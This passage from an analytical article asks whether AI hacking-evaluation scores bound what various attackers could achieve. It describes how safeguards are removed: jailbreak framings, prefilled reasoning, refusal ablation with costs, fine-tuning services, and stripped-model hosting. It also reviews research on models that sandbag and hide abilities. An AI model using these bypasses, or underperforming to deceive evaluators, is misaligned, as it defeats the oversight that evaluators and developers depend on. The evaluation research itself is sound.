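| Customer of a hosted model | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Prompt and scaffold, and sometimes the weights through a paid fine-tuning service | Skill at jailbreaking, little computing | The product as sold, attacked with jailbreaks |
| Person who downloads a stripped model | Any refusals that survived the removal | Prompt, scaffold and number of attempts | Enough skill to run a large model or rent access to one | That exact release in an ordinary scaffold |
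| Skilled user of open weights | Trained refusals, until the user removes them | Everything, including the weights | Machine-learning skill and up to a few thousand dollars to remove refusals, more for further training | A model that the evaluators stripped themselves, with serious elicitation |
| Weight thief | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them | Everything, but perhaps without the developer's software | A successful theft, data-center hardware and engineers | The developer's helpful-only model with the filters off |
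| Well-funded state team | None that would last | Everything, with private training data and human experts | Specialists and a large computing budget | A model trained for hacking that works alongside experts |

### Customers of hosted models

A customer has to get past both the model's refusals and the provider's filters without losing the account. If each blocked request had a 5% chance of leading to a ban, a customer who needed 20 blocked requests to find a working jailbreak would have about a 64% chance of losing the account. Evaluators working with the provider's agreement don't usually run this risk. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but an equally skilled criminal might need longer, or several accounts.

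Jailbreaks also go out of date. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and it can fix the ones reported to it. It also says that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehavior. A test that counts any successful jailbreak as a full bypass will therefore overstate what a customer can do.

Scores measured with the filters off, such as CAISI's for the US models, are even further from what an ordinary customer gets. But a criminal who passed OpenAI's account check with a stolen identity might see a similar jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance to the one Kassianik and colleagues saw.

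Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model's weights without getting a copy of them. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, showed that this could remove refusals from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. The provider still hosts the modified model and can monitor how the customer uses it, but a test that uses only prompts will understate what a fine-tuning customer can do.

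### People who download a stripped model

Someone who can't remove a model's refusals can use a version from which someone else has removed them. 10a Labs counted 3,471 such releases through March 2026, and people have kept releasing them as newer models come out. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

Running an open-weight model is harder than downloading it. GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-center hardware. Companies have begun to sell access to models they host themselves. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service that hosts open-weight models with their refusals already removed. Its customers need no hardware of their own and hardly any skill, but they give up some privacy because the company could log what they ask and the authorities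 could demand those logs.

The best test for this group uses the exact version that people download, including its faults. Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tests of third-party models come close to this. But testing only one release can understate the threat. The stripped Llama model that David and Gervais tested failed most of its runs because of tool errors, and a user who ran into those errors would probably try another version.

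The typical downloader is also likely to be worse than an evaluator at building a scaffold, so a score from a specialist's best setup could easily overstate what most downloaders would get. The original GLM-5.3 Flash solved about three times as many CyberGym tasks in one setup as in another.

### GLM-5.3 and the price of removing refusals

Anthropic's analysis of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides the most detailed recent evidence about a skilled user of open weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so the analysis suits its commercial interests, but others have tested the same model.

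Vonk explains that how often Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards depended on the method. In 50 attempts at each variant, the model complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the attack as a security exercise, 92% when they wrote the opening of its reasoning, and 100% after refusal ablation. A model can comply and still fail at the attack, so these rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed.

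The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on, but only the cover story could be tested on Claude in the same way. Anthropic's interface doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning, and customers can't edit the weights because they don't have them. The comparison is good evidence that keeping weights private makes misuse harder, but it gives no evidence of how long Claude's trained refusals would last if someone stole the weights.

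According to Vonk, Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), or roughly $4,400, on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. It estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both figures equal $2 per GPU-hour, so they seem to cover computing but not wages. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues spent less than $5 ablating a 70-billion-parameter model. The price for GLM-5.3 is far higher, but it would hardly stop a criminal group that could afford to run the model.

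The edited GLM-5.3 refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90% before the edit, and did no worse on science questions. These results are encouraging for using ablation in evaluations, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would work as a hacking agent, because short tests have missed serious damage in other models.

Many attackers may not need ablation. If GLM-5.3's response to a cover story varied at random from one try to the next, it would comply on at least one of two tries 87% of the time (1 − 0.36²). Ablation would matter more in a long attack, where a late refusal wastes the work already done. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if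 those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's. The table gives both sets of results as Vonk reports them.

| Evaluator and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking full control of open-source programs | 4 of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview, 6 of 100 |
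| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score, 44.4% |

GLM-5.3 looks almost level with the model it was compared with in Anthropic's tests, but well behind in CAISI's. This is partly because Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. The comparison models also differed. Anthropic used a model it had announced about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI used the best US models available and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind them on a combined measure, so the two findings agree better than the difference in scores would imply.

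A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts is too small to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets GLM-5.3's four successes on open-source programs as crossing a threshold, because GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The successes show that GLM-5.3 can sometimes take full control of a program, but they are weaker evidence of improvement. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight.

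Other testers support the general picture. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

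Anthropic's charge that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and was giving access only to selected security partners in the meantime. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but someone with the weights and a few thousand dollars could remove its safeguards.

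### What a small budget adds to compliance

Once a model complies, a skilled user can make it a better hacker. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent's hacking with very little computing. The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight coding model, running in an existing scaffold. It could learn only from its own attempts, with no help from a stronger model or outside material.

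The study covered five ways an attacker could improve the agent. During an attack, the attacker can run the agent more times, allow it more steps per run, or have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure. Before the attack, the attacker can train the model on its own successful solutions or have it redesign how the scaffold organizes the work. None is aimed at refusals, although training on successful solutions could reduce refusals as a side effect.

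Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious. The attacker can see whether an agent has recovered a hidden string or got into a restricted database, and so knows which attempts to keep and learn from.

Wei and colleagues raised the agent's performance on InterCode CTF by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using eight hours on one H100 chip at a cost of less than $36. A 40% gain would take an agent from solving half the tasks to solving 70% of them. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students. The final test had only 36 tasks, with another 54 set aside for the agent to practice on.

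Wei and colleagues scored the agent by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task. They normally ran each task 12 times and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where c is the number of successful runs and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 12. If 3 of the 12 runs succeed, pass@1 is 25%. With four tries, it is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The attacker has tripled the success rate without improving the model at all. The gains do shrink as the number of tries grows, and extra steps within a run don't help an agent that keeps repeating the same command.

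Extra tries are practical against downloaded software, but on a live network they may give the attacker away, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out. A login page may also lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues allow only one try in such cases. The attacker then has to learn beforehand, perhaps by practicing on a copy of the target built from what they could find out about it.

A test that counts the best of many tries is a reasonable match for an attacker who studies software at home, but it overstates what an attacker with one chance at a live network can do. A test with a single try and an off-the-shelf scaffold understates what either can do, because even the attacker with one chance can practice first.

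The 40% figure may not carry over to stronger models or harder tasks. OpenAI's far more expensive training of gpt-oss barely raised its scores on professional-level challenges. But Wei and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker no outside help, while a real attacker could use training data from the internet or solutions written by a better model. Kassianik and colleagues also found that spending more on each attempt still helped the newer models they ran on Cybench.

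### What attackers use in practice

Public reports of real attacks describe mostly hosted models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two reports by Anthropic, one on "vibe hacking" and one on what the company called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Saxe describes a style of attack in which a person manages a team of hacking agents, checking on them only now and then, as they break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines. The attackers in those reports worked through Anthropic's service, so they didn't need a refusal-stripped model. A person also directed their agents, whereas most published tests leave the agent to work alone and so may understate what an attacker and a model can do together.

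These reports can't show whether attackers prefer hosted models, because a company sees only its own customers. Nobody keeps comparable records for a model that runs on an attacker's own machines. Saxe worries most that this private use will spread the same way of working to criminals and state-linked groups, with no provider to notice.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums discussed jailbreaking GLM-5.2 for hacking soon after its release. They discussed using prompts, the easiest method to try. If that is typical, testers who use ablation or fine-tuning go further to remove refusals than many attackers would bother to.

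*GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks also counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and a victim who finds malicious commands on a server usually can't tell whether a model wrote them, or which one.

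### The weight thief

No public test directly measures what a weight thief could do. A thief escapes the provider's system-level safeguards but not the model's trained refusals, which can be strong. Even without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of OpenAI's blunt requests for attack work. But it did attempt exploit tasks in tests, so a thief who worded requests carefully could probably get some use out of such a model straight away.

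A developer's helpful-only model is the closest stand-in for a stolen model whose refusals the thief has removed. Testing it may slightly overstate what the thief could do, because it has none of the damage that ablation or fine-tuning can cause. The match would be exact if the thief stole the helpful-only version itself, so developers have good reason to guard those copies at least as closely as the models they sell.

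The thief also has to get the model running. Stolen weights are only files of numbers, so the thief needs enough chips to hold them, software that fits the model's design, and the format the model uses for instructions and the results of its commands. Developers of open-weight models usually publish what users need for this, but someone who steals a closed model may have to work it out, unless they stole the code as well. Mistakes in the setup would make the model look less skilled than it is, much as the original Gemma 4 31B's badly formatted commands could have done in a strict scaffold.

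The thief then needs a scaffold for hacking. A developer tests its helpful-only model on its own systems, with engineers who know the model well, so the model's score probably overstates what a thief could do in the first few weeks.

The same score may later be too low, because an evaluation has a deadline, while a thief can keep improving the scaffold and training the model for as long as it is worth using. That might be roughly as long as the lead of closed models over open ones, which AISI measured at 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A thief who steals a newly released model and takes three months to get it working has used up roughly half of that lead. Stealing the model before its release would give the thief a longer lead.

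The shrinking gap makes theft less attractive to criminals who can wait for the next open model. The narrowing matters less to a government that wants the best available model now, or wants to learn how a rival built it.

### State teams

A state team could be any of these attackers, but with more people and money. The gpt-oss study assumed a computing budget of up to $10 million, and a large state could spend more. Such a state may also have records of its own past operations to train on, a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and staff who can tell when a model is taking the wrong approach.

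Anthropic's sessions with its own researchers are the closest public evidence about that last advantage. As Vonk describes them, one researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a person spent 20 minutes guiding GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, which built a chain of exploits around a known flaw in Chrome in eight hours.

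Two sessions are too few to give a success rate, and their targets differed from those in the automated tests, but the results look much more impressive than 4 successes in 100 tasks. An expert who chooses a promising target and steps in at the right moments may get a lot more from a model than one would expect from its automated score. Budget also affects results, and the Chrome session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, nearly ten times what Kassianik and colleagues allowed most models per attempt on Cybench.

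Tests can also overstate a state team's chances. A state's targets often have defenders who watch for intruders, but AISI's range "The Last Ones" has none. An agent that finishes the range by trying everything might be detected within minutes on a guarded network. A good state team can also write exploits without AI already, so the model may mainly help it work faster and on more targets at once, which a success rate per task doesn't measure.

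## Whether the results are upper bounds

A model's score on a hacking test is a lower bound on what its weights can do, apart from random variation. If a model solves 30% of the tasks in one setup, it might solve more in another, and nobody can try every setup. Removing refusals may raise the score, but a better prompt, scaffold or training run could raise it further.

The score can also be an upper bound, but only for a stated actor. Let s(e) be the model's success rate with effort e, and let E be all the kinds of effort the actor could make. The most the actor can achieve is

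actor's limit = the largest s(e) for any e in E

An evaluator's result is an upper bound on this only if the evaluator's effort worked at least as well as the best effort in E. In practice, the evaluator has to match the actor in getting the model to comply, training it to hack, building a scaffold, allowing repeated tries and paying for computing. Falling short in just one of these can make the bound false.

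Removing refusals addresses only compliance. GLM-5.3 Flash with its refusals removed solved 36 of 120 CyberGym tasks in Zabihi and Pelaseyed's setup, while the original model solved 69 in someone else's. Unless the difference came from the grading, 36 is not an upper bound on what people who download the model can achieve, even without changing its weights.

At maximum reasoning effort, the original DeepSeek did better on CVE-Bench but worse on CyberGym. An evaluator who wants an upper bound therefore has to try several settings.

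### The same base model after more training

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, show how much the training condition can matter. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3, which attributes every gain to post-training, gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks solved | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 |
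| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks in CAISI's small sample. If an evaluator had removed its refusals in July 2026 and run ExploitBench, the score would probably have stayed near 24%. By August, less than two months after GLM-5.2 came out, that figure would have been 30 points too low as an upper bound on what someone with the weights could score.

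Lambert quotes Z.ai's explanation that it used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". These environments are simulated workspaces in which the model practices and earns rewards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai needed more of them than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". An outside evaluator of GLM-5.2 could hardly have predicted the effect of this training better than Z.ai did.

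Few attackers could repeat that training, so GLM-5.2's score might still have been a fair upper bound for a criminal who only removes the refusals, though not for a state with its own reinforcement learning team. The bound would also have applied only to GLM-5.2. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the same criminal could switch models and get the extra skill without doing any training.

### Whether trained-in skill was latent

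It is debatable whether GLM-5.2 already had GLM-5.3's extra skill in some latent form. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

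By this definition, GLM-5.2 probably lacked most of the extra skill, although nobody can rule out that some prompt would have elicited it. But the definition is too narrow for open-weight models because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it excludes abilities that a user with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

It seems more useful to ask how much training the ability takes. If a model improves a lot after seeing one solved example, it must have had most of the skill already, because one example usually can't contain it, whereas a model that needs long practice in a huge number of environments has mostly learned something new. There is no sharp line between these cases, but researchers can still state an upper bound if they specify how much training it allows for.

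### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Evaluators normally can't check whether they have brought out everything a model can do, because they have no independent measure of its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models with about seven billion parameters to work normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed the true ability, which they then tried to recover without the password.

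On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used. An evaluator might have only weak demonstrations like these if the model can hack better than the people testing it.

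Without any good demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but it did badly in math, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to hide it afterward.

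Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to reach in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by combining passwords with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model resisted prompting on a coding task but not fine-tuning.

Later results are less clear-cut. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. They used a base version and an instruction-following version of a Mistral model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password. The figures for methods that change the weights are averages over five trials.

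| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-following | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
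| Training a few selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Fine-tuning had worked very well for Greenblatt and colleagues, but on the password-locked models it did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did twice as well as the examples. The researchers' own method, training a few attention heads, was the most consistent but came first in only two columns of the table. An evaluator who used only one of these methods, whichever it was, would have badly underestimated at least one of the four models.

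### When a model underperforms without refusing

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. The closest evidence on hacking comes from a contest that the UK's AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team tried to identify those two. A model called Oak, built from Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed only on InterCode CTF, the set of high-school security challenges.

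The second team judged only one of the five models correctly when it relied on prompting, transcripts and readings of the models' activations. Once it could train the models, it got two right. Prompts often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of models that were hiding something.

Recovering the ability was easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on a single correct solution to a task of the same kind restored both sandbagging models to full performance, although the team tried this on Oak's security challenges only after the contest. Training Oak on reasoning or ordinary coding tasks did not improve its score on those challenges, so an evaluator may need good examples of hacking specifically.

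Taylor and colleagues also tried anti-refusal training. It cut refusals almost to zero but recovered none of the hidden ability, and most test scores fell. Hofstätter and colleagues had recovered hidden ability with this method. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work often used training examples much closer to the tests, which could explain the difference. An evaluator using the methods in the preceding sections could therefore remove every refusal from a model like Oak and still greatly underestimate what it can do.

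Researchers deliberately built these models to have hidden abilities, so it isn't known whether ordinary models have them too. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that anti-refusal training could itself cause the problem, if it stops a model from openly declining but leaves it underperforming without saying so.

The right password raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. The extra 22 or so points can't come from the ability the researchers had locked away. The example may have taught Oak something, such as how to use its tools properly, or brought out skill that even the password hadn't. So a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model had that much hidden ability.

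Later research has improved methods for both recovering and hiding abilities. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all the hidden ability of some models with help only from a weaker model. They first trained the models on the weaker model's worked examples, then used the weaker model as the grader for reinforcement learning. But Finke and colleagues built a model that kept withholding software vulnerabilities even after prompting and light training, so a failed attempt to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

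### Using changes to the weights to bound unseen prompts

An evaluator can use a method stronger than prompting to try to get an upper bound on what someone could make a model do with prompts alone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

One study used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B from which researchers had tried to erase hazardous biology knowledge, each with one of eight methods. The study tested whether five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of change to the models' activations or weights could recover the knowledge. In the version that best combined forgetting with general ability, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP had dropped from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so someone who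 tested only prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone, but the best change to the model raised it to 66%.

Che and colleagues tested whether such changes could also stand in for prompt attacks not yet invented. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, AISI supplied a private attack that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

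Gentler changes, such as disturbing the activations or fine-tuning on unrelated text, recovered less of the knowledge, but their success on a model better predicted whether prompts would also succeed. The correlations with prompting success were weaker for AISI's attack.

Fine-tuning thus gave a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper bound, since on five models it fell short of AISI's attack. It is a much weaker guide to what a skilled user could achieve if they can also fine-tune the model, perhaps more effectively.

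The study also didn't test hacking by agents. Its main results come from giving versions of one small model multiple-choice biology questions, and a smaller experiment tested nine models' compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can damage a model's use of tools even when it leaves the model's knowledge intact, so in a long attack, a customer with a good jailbreak and an undamaged model might instead do better than an evaluator using the fine-tuned model.

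### Small samples and lucky runs

Even if the evaluator's effort matches the actor's, chance can make the result too low. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, partly because Kimi K3 ran arbitrary code on none of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. But a model with a success rate p fails on all 41 with probability (1 − p)⁴¹. Setting this to 5% gives

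p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

At 95% confidence, K3's true success rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, someone who tried it on 1,000 similar bugs might exploit 70 of them. To get the upper limit below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 tasks without a success.

Trying each of the 41 bugs ten times doesn't solve this. Suppose a model can reliably exploit 5% of all such bugs and none of the others. A random sample of 41 would include none of the exploitable bugs about 12% of the time, and more tries at the same sample would not reveal the model's ability. The calculation also assumes the bugs are a fair sample of what an attacker will face, but attackers can pick targets that suit the model.

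Reporting the best score from several versions of a model overestimates its ability. Suppose an evaluator removes a model's refusals in five ways, and every version has a true success rate of 30%. On 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves each score by four or five percentage points. If this variation is independent across versions, the best of the five will score about 35% on average. Taylor and colleagues' example has this problem, because the team trained on one solution for many rounds and kept the round with the largest gain on the test.

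Choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring it on another avoids inflating its score. An inflated score errs on the side of caution in an upper bound, but the size of the error depends on luck and the number of versions, so it can't make up for a weak scaffold or missing training. Giving the model several tries at each task is different, because an attacker who can see which try worked benefits from the extra tries.

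A single training run can mislead more than a single test run over many tasks. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once on each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, which gives a standard error of only about one point, so luck can't explain its seven-point lead over GLM-5.2. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it to recover its performance on school science questions. Over five trials it averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs near 91% and one near 19% would produce those figures. In that case, an evaluator who fine-tuned once and got the bad run would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

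### Larger budgets

Many scores are still rising when the evaluation budget runs out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens on the simulated network "The Last Ones". The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was still making progress at the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget, so the 22-step average is not an upper bound. The 30% completion rate is also not very precise, since ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 7% to 65%.

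Budgets change comparisons between models too. In Z.ai's ExploitGym runs, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased GLM-5.3's successes from 105 to 130 and Kimi K3's from 36 to 70. GLM-5.3 solved nearly three times as many tasks as K3 with the short limit, but less than twice as many with the long one.

An evaluator can get some reassurance by plotting the score against the budget. If the last two doublings of the budget didn't raise the score, another doubling probably won't raise it much in the same scaffold, though a better scaffold still could.

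### When the remaining gap may be small

An evaluator's score may still be close to what many actors could reach, especially if the original model refuses nothing on the test or the developer has a helpful-only version to test. A careful developer's score is more likely to overestimate than underestimate what someone could achieve by downloading the model and only prompting it.

Some evidence suggests that the gap can be small. OpenAI's hacking-specific training barely raised gpt-oss's scores, and AISI thinks its figures for open-weight models are only slightly too low. GLM-5.3 is the main reason not to generalize from this. Z.ai's training was much broader than OpenAI's, so the gap is most likely to be small for actors who train the model lightly or not at all.

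The test also limits how much better methods could raise a score. They could add at most 15.5 points to GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, but up to 85 points to its 15% on ExploitGym. This limit applies only to the score, because a model that solves every task may still have skill that only a harder test would reveal.

### What a defensible statement has to specify

Someone who calls a score an upper bound needs to state:

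- which actor it applies to, and whether that actor can change the prompt, the scaffold or the weights
- which copy of the model the evaluator tested, how many refusals remained, and how the evaluator checked for damage
- how much hacking training the model received, and with what data
- which scaffold and tools it had, how many tries it got at each task, and whether one success was enough
- the limit on tokens, time or money, and whether the score was still rising there
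- what kinds of target the tasks represent, and the confidence level
- the date, since better scaffolds and training methods will appear.

The public results suggest that in July 2026, a person who only prompted Kimi K3, with a scaffold and budget no better than the agencies', could have used at most about 7% of browser-engine bugs like those in ExploitBench to run arbitrary code (95% confidence). The results don't support the same limit for someone who trains K3's published weights to write exploits.
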